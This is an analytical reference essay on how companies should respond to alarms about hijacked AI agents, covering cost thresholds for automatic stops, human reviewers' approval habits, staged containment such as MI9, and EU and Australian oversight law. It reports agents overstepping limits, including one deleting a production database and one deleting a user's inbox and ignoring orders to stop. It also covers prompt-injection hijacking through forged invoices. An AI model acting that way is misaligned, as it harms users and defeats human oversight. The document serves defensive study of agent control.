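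A test should also cover earlier threats. Sangfor's pipeline uses the F1 score, which combines missed threats and false alarms into one number out of 100. It releases only classifiers that score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. Because the pipeline compares each version with the one before, small losses could add up over several rounds. After six rounds, however, the classifier scored higher than the original on five of six general safety tests and only slightly lower on the sixth.

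Rules written as code need a security review too. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write small programs to check agents' actions. On average, more than 20% of these programs contained security vulnerabilities. A separate auditing model reduced the share from 45% to 8% in one set of programming tasks. Another language model counted the vulnerable programs, so these figures are only as reliable as its judgement.

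### Staged release and preserved evidence

After the tests, a company can run a new rule or model in report-only mode, then apply it to a few agents before the rest. These stages have to last long enough for uncommon tasks to come up. For example, a rule that blocks changes to bank details will look harmless until a supplier changes banks.

The invoice company also needs protection while it tests a narrower permanent rule. It could hold all payments to changed accounts for two days. If the hold expires automatically, nobody has to remember to lift it.

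Each rule or training example should link to the incident that prompted it, so that staff can find and undo everything that came from the incident if it turns out to be a false alarm. Undoing a change is fairly easy with Membrane, because its entries are readable and staff can delete them individually. With a fine-tuned model, the company has to restore the old version or train again without the bad examples.

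Sangfor trains each new classifier from the same starting model, using all the examples it has kept. It can therefore discard a bad version completely, as long as it also removes that version's examples from the training set. Otherwise the next version will learn from them again.

The company should save evidence before it repairs anything. Matsuoka recommends keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them and recording a digital fingerprint of every component, including the model, memory, startup instructions, tools and settings. Investigators can compare these with earlier fingerprints to see which parts have changed. They can then rerun the attack on an isolated copy of the agent, replacing one part at a time, to find which replacement stops it.

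## When does waiting for a person cost more than a mistaken stop?

Waiting for a person does more damage than a mistaken stop when an alarm has a fair chance of being right and the harm grows quickly. The threshold used so far compares stopping an agent with doing nothing, but a company can also let the agent run while an analyst checks the alarm.

As before, p is the probability that the alarm is right and C the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Let r be the damage a hijacked agent does per minute, and t the minutes until the analyst decides. Assume for now that the analyst is always right. Stopping at once costs (1 − p)C on average, and waiting costs prt, so stopping at once is cheaper when

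p > C / (C + rt)

At the invoice company, a mistaken stop costs $2,000. If a hijacked payment agent sends four $250 transfers a minute, r is $1,000 a minute. With a 15-minute review, the threshold is 2,000/17,000, or about 12%. As in the earlier example, the thief can take at most $100,000, so waiting 100 minutes or more is no better than ignoring the alarm.

| Time until the analyst decides | Loss if the alarm is right | Share of alarms that must be right to justify stopping at once |
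|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1,000 | 67% |
| 15 minutes | $15,000 | 12% |
| 45 minutes | $45,000 | 4.3% |
| 100 minutes or more | $100,000 | 2.0% |

The formula also gives the longest review worth waiting for, which is (1 − p)C / (pr) minutes. For a detector whose alarms are right about half the time, that is about two minutes. For one whose alarms are right 2% of the time, it is about 105 minutes. The thief has taken everything by then, so an automatic stop is never better than waiting.

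### How fast attacks move

The best recent figures on breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first entry and the move to a second system, come from companies that investigate intrusions. CrowdStrike found that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In one case, the intruders had copied data out within four minutes. ReliaQuest, another security vendor, found an average of 34 minutes among its own customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

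Attackers who use AI can be faster than these averages. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder in a company's Amazon cloud environment in November 2025.

These attackers broke into networks and cloud accounts. Someone who hijacks an agent may do harm sooner, because the agent already has access that an intruder would first have to gain. Whoever hijacks the invoice company's payment agent, for example, can send money immediately.

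*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22-second figure mainly reflects how criminals divide the work and does not measure how soon the damage begins.

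Many intrusions also last far longer than any review. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days before an intruder was detected, a period known as dwell time, and Sophos (2026) found a median of three days in 661 cases. Waiting another fifteen minutes for a reviewer matters little while an intruder is only looking around, but a great deal once the intruder starts stealing or encrypting data.

Waiting for a person often does more harm than a mistaken stop when few people are at work. Sophos found that criminals launched 88% of ransomware attacks and 79% of data thefts outside business hours. Since 76% of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week, criminals clearly prefer those hours for ransomware, but only slightly for data theft.

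Neither Mandiant nor Sophos found that AI had transformed attacks by 2025. Even the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left people some time to react. According to SANS, it probed quietly for three days before launching many attacks in parallel on the fourth day. The weekend's alerts paged nobody, so paging someone might have helped as much as an automatic stop.

### How long people take

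Good measurements of human response times are scarce. The most direct figures come from a survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), in which a thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes and an average of 75. Prophet Security sells AI tools for this work, so it benefits if human analysts look slow.

The median organisation in that survey received about 100 alerts a day. At 45 minutes each, they would take 75 hours, enough to fill nine analysts' eight-hour shifts. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed security team most often had between 2 and 10 people, and that 79% of security operations centres ran around the clock. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes at least four people, so a team of ten can have only two on duty at night. In the 2026 edition of the survey, practitioners named staffing as their main challenge more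 often than any other problem, though only 14% did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* (2026).

Alarms also queue up when the team is small. The first detector in the worked example raised about 51 alarms a day, or 2.1 an hour. One analyst who takes an average of 15 minutes per alarm can handle four an hour. If alarms arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average of 1/(4 − 2.1) hours, or about 32 minutes, from alarm to decision. That delay lowers the threshold for stopping at once from 12% to about 6%. If each alarm takes 45 minutes, the analyst can handle only 1.3 an hour and never catches up.

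*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 73 attacks on an imitation of a large company's systems. When people reviewed every alert, they did 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate suspects without approval, people did six reviews a day and the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 attacks.

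The simulation assumed the human delays, so the 28.7-minute figure is weak evidence about real analysts. The drop from 32 attacks to 17 is more useful. The model could also close alerts it judged harmless, and some of those were real attacks. A company could avoid much of this loss by letting the tool stop agents but never dismiss an alert, though this would require more reviews.

### How well people review

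This section has so far assumed that the analyst is always right, but the largest test of people supervising an agent suggests that many reviewers would not be. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the command in one of Claude Code's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them, so a person checking its work would have added little protection.

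The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic's figures on ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts probably concern harmless commands. When the agent proposes a whole plan, users reject 39%. They may pay more attention to a plan, or they may dislike the agent's approach.

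In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Their approval rate varied by action, with 88% letting the agent phone an airport to confirm a flight, about a third letting it read private messages, and 21% letting it announce publicly that they were travelling.

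Asking participants less often did not help. When a model handled routine actions and participants saw only ten prompts, they approved 46% of the excessive actions, and the difference from those asked more often could have been due to chance. A third group wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. Most chose to be asked each time, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw.

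Participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, about 13 people would have to work without a break to check an agent that takes 100 actions a minute.

Professionals do not always review carefully either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than other developers, and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap. The data are self-reported and come from volunteers.

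Experts may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

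In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made their errors larger but no more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than the general public.

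None of this research on automation bias concerns people supervising agents, but it suggests a trained analyst could do much better than Anthropic's testers. That advantage may shrink during a long shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) counts falling accuracy over a shift and too many false alarms among the signs of alert fatigue.

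### What a poor reviewer changes

Let d be the share of real attacks that the reviewer recognises, e the share of healthy agents that the reviewer stops by mistake, and H the total harm if nobody stops the attack. Stopping at once is now cheaper when

p > (1 − e)C / ((1 − e)C + drt + (1 − d)H)

With H at $100,000 and a 15-minute review, this gives:

| Reviewer | Attacks recognised | Healthy agents stopped | Share of alarms that must be right to justify stopping at once |
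|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Lets nearly every agent continue | 13.6% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Approves nearly every stop | 100% | 90% | 1.3% |

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's test, and the other error rates are invented. Both kinds of reviewer error strengthen the case for stopping agents at once. A reviewer who habitually lets agents continue misses most attacks, so waiting is almost as bad as ignoring the alarm. A reviewer who habitually accepts the security tool's advice stops nearly all the healthy agents the tool would have stopped, but 15 minutes later. But if only 1% of a tool's alarms are right, the company loses money by stopping agents automatically, whoever the reviewer is.

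### Holding an action while someone looks

A company can often avoid choosing between waiting for an analyst and stopping the whole agent by holding only the suspicious action until the analyst decides. For example, it could keep a payment agent's transfers in a queue and let the agent continue reading invoices.

Let h be the cost per minute of holding a healthy agent's work. If the hold prevents all the damage, it costs (1 − p)ht on average, compared with prt for letting the agent run. Both costs grow until the analyst decides, so t cancels out, and the hold is better when

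p > h / (h + r)

If a delay costs the invoice company $10 a minute, the threshold is only about 1%. With a perfect reviewer who takes 15 minutes, the average costs per alarm are:

| Response | 2% of alarms are right | 49% of alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run during the review | $280 | $7,310 |
| Stop the agent at once | $1,960 | $1,030 |
| Hold the transfers during the review | $147 | $77 |

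A hold can therefore work well even with a mediocre detector, but its success still depends on the reviewer. The good reviewer from the previous table misses one attack in five. With that reviewer and the better detector, a hold costs about $9,900 per alarm, mostly because the reviewer releases stolen payments, so stopping the agent is much cheaper. Someone still has to decide whether to restore a stopped agent and could make the same mistake, but they have time to investigate properly first.

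*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a general rule for when a machine may respond without waiting for approval. An accountable person sets an "action envelope" in advance, made up of responses that the company can reverse soon enough to tolerate a mistake. The machine carries these out immediately, and people audit them afterwards. Any other response needs approval first, and the machine may not use a response that cannot wait for it.

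Whether a response can be reversed depends on when it happens, because lifting a hold does not recover lost time. In Canale's simulation, the automatic system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets, including an engineer whom it isolated during an incident. The company could reconnect the engineer in seconds, but the incident would have continued while the engineer was isolated. Stopping an agent that is moving traffic away from a failing server would cause the same problem.

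Deadlines also make h rise suddenly. Holding a transfer for 15 minutes at noon may cost nothing, but holding a tax payment past the bank's last payment run on the day it is due could mean a penalty. The company could give the tool a list of such deadlines and have it page a second analyst as each deadline approaches.

The tool also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If a hold releases the payments after an hour, a thief who strikes on Friday night only has to wait. If the hold never expires, a false alarm can block payments all weekend. The invoice company could hold payments to new accounts until someone decides, and release payments to suppliers whose details have not changed for years.

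### Harm that finishes first

Some actions do all their harm before anyone can respond. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, and a password sent to a stranger is exposed as soon as the message arrives. Even a fast tool that reads logs will usually act too late, because logs record what the agent has already done. The company needs to require approval or set a technical limit before such actions.

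Telling an agent to ask first is not enough. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

A check outside the agent is more reliable. Anthropic says auto mode stopped one of its own agents from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. It also blocked an agent about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a server cluster). Auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

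Human approval before an action has the weaknesses already described, so the request should be easy to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. A clerk at the invoice company could approve one list of forty payments, with any changed bank details at the top, instead of answering forty separate prompts.

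A technical limit works even when nobody is watching, as long as the agent cannot change it. Suppose the payment service caps total payments to new accounts at $500 until a clerk has confirmed the accounts by phone. A thief who uses new accounts can then take at most $500, however long the analyst takes. If a mistaken stop still costs $2,000, stopping the agent at once is cheaper than waiting only when more than 80% of alarms are right. However, the limit also delays large payments to genuine new suppliers until the phone call.

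## Which decisions should stay with people?

A security tool can reasonably restrict one agent for a short time without human approval, because staff can quickly lift a mistaken restriction. People should decide whether to stop many agents at once, delete or retrain an agent, or restore an agent's access after a suspected attack. Official advice suggests this division but doesn't detail it, and the law so far requires little of it.

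### Official advice

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advised organisations to set up "trigger-action protocols", which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also advised having a person approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. These recommendations can seem to conflict, because an automatic restriction can itself be a serious mistake. If the invoice company's agents share one service account, a playbook that disables the account stops every payment.

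The company can follow both recommendations if it rates the security tool's own responses. The agencies tell organisations to rate agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They meant this for agents' ordinary work, but the method also suits the tool's responses. Taking away the payment agent's payment tool for an hour would get a low rating, so the platform could do it without approval. Disabling the shared account also restricts permissions, but it would get a high rating and need approval.

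For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high-stakes actions, approval by a person as well. Approval by other agents is probably weaker protection for security responses than for ordinary work. Agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may all make the same mistake.

The agencies also want a system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide when the system needs approval. A security tool built on an AI model should therefore not be able to skip approval because it classifies an alarm as urgent. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, so the tool should not be able to hide a mistake by deleting them.

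In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice. The agency says agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" if organisations use them appropriately. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy as confidence grows. It also recommends clear approval points for higher-risk actions, and that staff be able to review what the AI has done and reverse it where necessary.

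The May guidance is more restrictive because it limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Both documents would let an agent gather evidence about the payment agent's forty transfers, but the May guidance seems to rule out letting an agent disable every other agent in a company, which is a high-risk and sensitive task. CrowdStrike's switch, which an administrator has to trigger, is closer to what the agencies describe. These recommendations are expert judgement, and neither document gives figures on how often approval prevents a mistake.

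### Four questions for each response

A company can turn these ratings into a decision by asking whether staff can undo the response, how many agents or services it affects, how strong the evidence is, and whether an outsider could have caused the alarm.

Staff can judge how reversible an action is and how far its effects reach when they write the playbook, because deleting an agent, for example, is hard to undo whatever the alarm was. They can assess the evidence and whether an outsider may be involved only after an alarm occurs. The table below is this reference's synthesis, and no agency has issued or tested it.

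| Response | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Evidence needed | If an outsider could have caused the alarm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool | Yes, within minutes | One function of one agent | One plausible alarm | Remove it, and set aside the document behind the alarm | The security platform, which notifies a person |
| Pause one agent | Usually, if its working state was kept | The agent and whatever waits for its work | An alarm likely enough to justify the cost | Look for a second source that the outsider cannot write | The platform, while a person watches. A person first if most work depends on the agent |
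| Revoke a shared identity | Slowly, since staff may have to restart every agent | Every agent that uses the identity | Signs of a stolen credential or of several hijacked agents | Check for malware that reacts to revocation | One person |
| Stop a fleet | Slowly, with some work lost | Every agent, and perhaps customers | Independent signs from several agents | Consider that a shutdown may be the attacker's aim | Two people, or the platform under narrow conditions they approved in advance |
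| Delete an agent | Sometimes not at all | The agent and the evidence it holds | A finished investigation | Keep the agent paused | One person, after saving a copy |
| Retrain an agent | Only by restoring an old copy | Every later task | Confirmed incidents, and tests on legitimate tasks | Treat the incident as possible poisoning | One person, after the tests |
| Restore access | Staff can revoke it again, but may not be able to undo what the agent does meanwhile | Everything the agent can use | The cause of the alarm, and signs that it is gone | Check that the outsider's material is gone too | One person, though a script can do the work |

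An action's reach depends on how much work it stops, which may have little to do with the number of agents it affects. Pausing the payment agent affects only one agent, but it stops every payment. The platform should therefore hold suspicious transfers and let the analyst decide whether to pause the agent fully, at least while someone is on duty.

The threshold from the previous section, C / (C + rt), puts numbers on this. C is the cost of a mistaken stop, r is the damage per minute, and t is the number of minutes until an analyst decides. Suppose again that a thief takes $1,000 a minute and a review lasts 15 minutes. If the cost of a mistake grows in proportion to the number of agents, the thresholds are:

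| Response | Cost if mistaken | Share of alarms that must be right to justify acting without review |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | $2,000 | 12% |
| Revoke an identity that 10 agents share | $20,000 | 57% |
| Stop a fleet of 100 | $200,000 | 93% |

Few detectors come close to 93%. But these figures apply only if the thief controls one agent. If the thief controls all ten agents on the shared identity and takes $10,000 a minute, the threshold for revoking that identity falls back to 12%. A broad response therefore requires evidence of an equally broad attack, which one very suspicious agent does not provide.

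Deletion can always wait for a person's approval, because a paused agent does no more harm than a deleted one. Requiring approval also adds little delay to retraining, which takes hours or days anyway.

Restoring access needs care, even though it comes at the end of an incident. After a false alarm, every extra minute of lockout costs money, and staff will want to bring the agents back quickly. But if the attack was real, restoring access too early lets the attacker continue. In a mass false alarm like the Entra lockouts, one person can confirm the cause and then have a script restore access.

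Staff can often easily tell whether an outsider could have caused an alarm by checking who can write the data behind it. Anyone can email the invoice company a forged invoice, but only its own staff can change the spending limits. An outsider's involvement is a reason to aim the response at the outsider's material first, but it doesn't make the alarm false, since hijacking an agent usually starts with text from outside.

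### Steps between watching and stopping

To act early, a security tool needs milder responses than a full stop. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a control system with four levels of containment. Its main example is a trading agent. If a security tool abruptly stops one, the bank using it may be left holding investments without the offsetting trades that protect it from price changes.

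1. At the monitoring level, the agent keeps working while the system records more of its activity and sends high-risk decisions to a person.
2. Under planning intervention, the agent can finish its current task but cannot start new plans until someone has reviewed it.
3. Under tool restriction, it loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. In isolation, it runs in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but fake results, so staff can see what it would have done.

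MI9 terminates an agent only when these levels have failed to contain a critical violation. It also tracks which agents created which sub-agents, so a restricted agent cannot avoid the restriction by passing its work to a sub-agent.

The order of the levels would not suit every agent. Planning intervention lets the current task finish, which is a poor choice if the task is a theft, so for the payment agent, removing the payment tool should come first. Isolation has to cover the agent's messages too, because an agent that receives a fake confirmation could tell the matching agent that an invoice is paid, and the company's records would then be wrong.

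MI9 sets how strictly an agent is treated by scoring it from 0 to 3 on each of twelve capabilities. These measure its autonomy, its ability to adapt, and how much it retains between sessions. MI9 divides the total by 36 to get an index and sorts agents into four tiers, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An agent with 24 points scores 0.67, which puts it in the third tier. Agents in higher tiers face stricter containment for the same violation.

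This index measures what an agent can do, not what happens when it stops. Others may depend on the most capable agents, so a strict rule for high tiers could interrupt work where mistakes do the most harm. Wang and colleagues partly address this with a second set of example scores for the context, including the money at risk, the difficulty of recovery and the urgency of the work.

The example for an investment bank is more concrete. A top-tier trading agent gets closer monitoring when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses tools if it tries to trade something it isn't permitted to trade, and it is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of its limit. Staff can check each of these conditions without asking a model to judge the agent's intentions.

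The evidence for MI9 is weak. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write 1,033 scenarios, produce the logs and score the results. In this simulation, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations and blocked 58% of attempts, while two combinations of existing tools blocked 12% and 2%. The paper's false positive rate is the share of detections that were wrong, so it does not show how often MI9 would interrupt an agent that was behaving properly. The researchers did not test MI9 on working agents or against an attacker who tries to evade it. They also did not measure whether agents got more work done under the milder levels than after a full stop, which is the main reason for having those levels.

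The MI9 paper also seems to go too far in claiming that late log entries can make its rules miss a violation but never cause a false alarm, so the system will never halt legitimate work by mistake. One of its rules flags a bank transfer unless a manager's approval follows within 60 seconds. If the log entry for a real approval arrives late, that rule could flag a legitimate transfer.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes proportional responses to much larger emergencies. The paper concerns AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It sorts responses into three classes:

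| Class | Scale of the response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, automated kill switches |
| 1 | Major restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off electricity or industrial production |

Nobody has tested this framework, and the invoice company would never need anything beyond Class 0. Still, two of its ideas apply at any scale. Gruetzemacher argues that the damage needed to justify a class of response should roughly equal the damage the response would cause. The thresholds above rest on similar reasoning. The paper also reserves the most drastic steps for the highest level of authority. It generally rejects automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, with a possible exception for emergencies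 in which people can no longer carry out the response properly.

When systems accidentally interact too quickly or spiral out of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. The systems should then restart in a limited "safe mode" while staff run checks. If an AI system is actively resisting control, however, each restriction should stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it sooner would restart the incident.

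When an alarm goes off, a company often can't tell whether the cause is an accident or an attack, as with the payment agent's forty transfers. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper does not explain how to distinguish the two. A company can work around this by treating each kind of access separately. It could let a restriction on reading invoices reset automatically, as if the cause were an accident, and keep large transfers blocked until a person has ruled out an attack.

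### Limits on the security tool

The security tool itself needs limits, because a faulty or hijacked one can stop more agents than any single attacker could. The May guidance includes versions of several, such as rate limits, phased deployment and tested incident response, though mainly as controls on ordinary agents.

| Limit | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A cap on stops per hour | A faulty rule or score that flags every agent |
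| A trial on a few agents | A new detector that makes more mistakes than its tests suggested |
| Restrictions that expire | A false alarm that nobody reviews |
| Two approvers for fleet-wide action | One person's mistake, or one stolen administrator account |
| Rehearsed restoration | A lockout that staff cannot reverse |

Someone other than the security agent has to enforce its limits. If the agent can raise them itself, an attacker who hijacks it can raise them too.

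In the worked example of 10,000 sessions a day, the detector raises about two alarms an hour. If alarms are independent, it will raise more than ten in an hour only about once in eight years, so a cap of ten stops an hour would almost never limit it in normal operation. A faulty update that flags every session would reach the cap in under 90 seconds.

Once the tool reaches its cap on stopped sessions, it should page someone and switch to a milder response, such as holding transfers. Suppose about 104 sessions begin in the 15 minutes before an analyst removes the faulty rule. Without a cap, the tool stops all of them, which costs about $208,000. With the cap, it stops ten and holds the transfers of the other 94. At $10 a minute for each held agent, the total is at most about $34,000.

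An attacker can still use up the cap with false alarms and then begin the theft, but this is less of a problem here because the tool keeps holding transfers. The company can also count alarms by cause, so ten alarms from one supplier's invoices count as only one of the ten stops. The attacker would then need ten unrelated ways to trigger the tool.

An attacker who wants disruption rather than money could trigger ten stops every hour, or 240 a day. At $2,000 each, the stops would cost $480,000 a day. A second cap of 80 stops a day would limit the cost to $160,000 and would rarely affect an ordinary day, which has about 51 alarms.

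**Expiry.** Restrictions that expire are open to a similar objection, because a patient thief can wait for them to end. Whether a company should accept this depends on the strength of the alarm. Suppose the tool holds the payment agent's transfers at 6 pm on Friday and nobody looks until 8 am on Monday. At $10 a minute, a mistaken hold costs $37,200 over the weekend. Letting the hold expire on Friday night could cost $100,000 if the alarm is right. Keeping the hold is cheaper when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds

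37,200 / (37,200 + 100,000) ≈ 27%

By this measure, a hold should expire if the alarm has a 2% chance of being right, but stay in place if the chance is 49%.

A thief who knows that restrictions expire after a weak alarm will try to trigger only a weak one. The company can limit how much the thief can steal by lifting the restriction in stages, first allowing payments to established suppliers while keeping a $500 limit on payments to new accounts. The tool can also restart the waiting period if the agent keeps attempting the blocked action, although a healthy agent may retry too.

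Expiry works better for permissions than for restrictions, because an agent loses access when a forgotten permission expires but regains it when a forgotten restriction does. The May guidance recommends expiry timers on authority that one agent passes to another.

Requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide stop reduces needless stops but makes missing an attack more likely. The good reviewer from the previous section recognises 80% of attacks and wrongly approves 10% of needless stops. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, they allow 1% of needless stops but approve a stop in only 64% of attacks.

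Asking three people and acting when any two agree works better:

| Rule | Attacks recognised | Needless stops approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 10% |
| Both of two people | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of three people | 90% | 2.8% |

Asking a third person can also save time when two answers are needed. If each person's response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes, getting answers from both of two people takes 22.5 minutes on average, while getting two answers from three people takes 12.5. The gains shrink if all three look at the same misleading dashboard, and a small company may not have three people on call at night. One person should still be able to order a hold while waiting for the others.

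The May guidance recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages, and a company can treat its security tool the same way. At first, the tool might only report what it would have done. Later it could remove an agent's access to individual tools, and later still pause agents. Each increase in autonomy should depend on the tool's record. Suppose the company will allow automatic pauses only if more than 12% of alarms are right. If staff review 50 alarms and find that 10 were right, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%, at 95% confidence, so it might still be below 12%. If 20 out of 100 were right, the range would be about 13% to 29%, and the tool would qualify. An attacker could behave well during a trial, so the company should keep checking afterwards.

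### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Revoking an agent's token after a payment but before the payment is recorded might not meet that standard.

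Article 14 gives people the power to intervene but does not generally require them to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. This two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

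None of these duties applied at the start of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, hiring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
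| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market have until August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Many security tools will fall outside Article 14 even then. An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component, but the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, classifies a tool that watches an energy grid's networks for intruders as not high-risk. That tool only alerts staff and works separately from the systems that control the grid. A tool that looks for anomalies in the grid's operation and supports decisions about shutting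 it down is high-risk.

A security tool that can itself disconnect grid equipment falls between these examples, and the draft leaves its status unclear. A system outside the infrastructure category may also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not cover the invoice company's agents. If the company used an agent to screen job applicants, it would need a way for people to stop that agent, but a security tool could still stop the agent without a person's approval.

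The Act also tries to deal with reviewers who approve whatever a machine recommends, by requiring developers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, including the system's design and the setting where people use it, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. The case of the reviewers in the previous section supports this criticism, because a warning about automation bias would do little for someone who has eight seconds for each decision.

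The Australian Government's agentic AI standard requires government agencies to keep a human in or on the loop for any agentic system and to make a person accountable for its decisions. If an agency's security tool is itself an agent, it therefore cannot respond without human supervision. A conventional SOAR platform with fixed playbooks would probably not count as an agent.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes content or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's terms must let the user complain. The original suspension can be fully automatic, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it solely by automated means.

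This rule covers services that store users' content and distribute it to the public, except those run by small companies. A site where developers publish code would usually be covered, so a company whose agent lost its account there could insist that a person be involved in handling its complaint. A service that only runs models for paying customers probably would not be covered, so the rule may not have helped the customers Anthropic banned by mistake or the Antigravity subscribers who complained of automated rejections.
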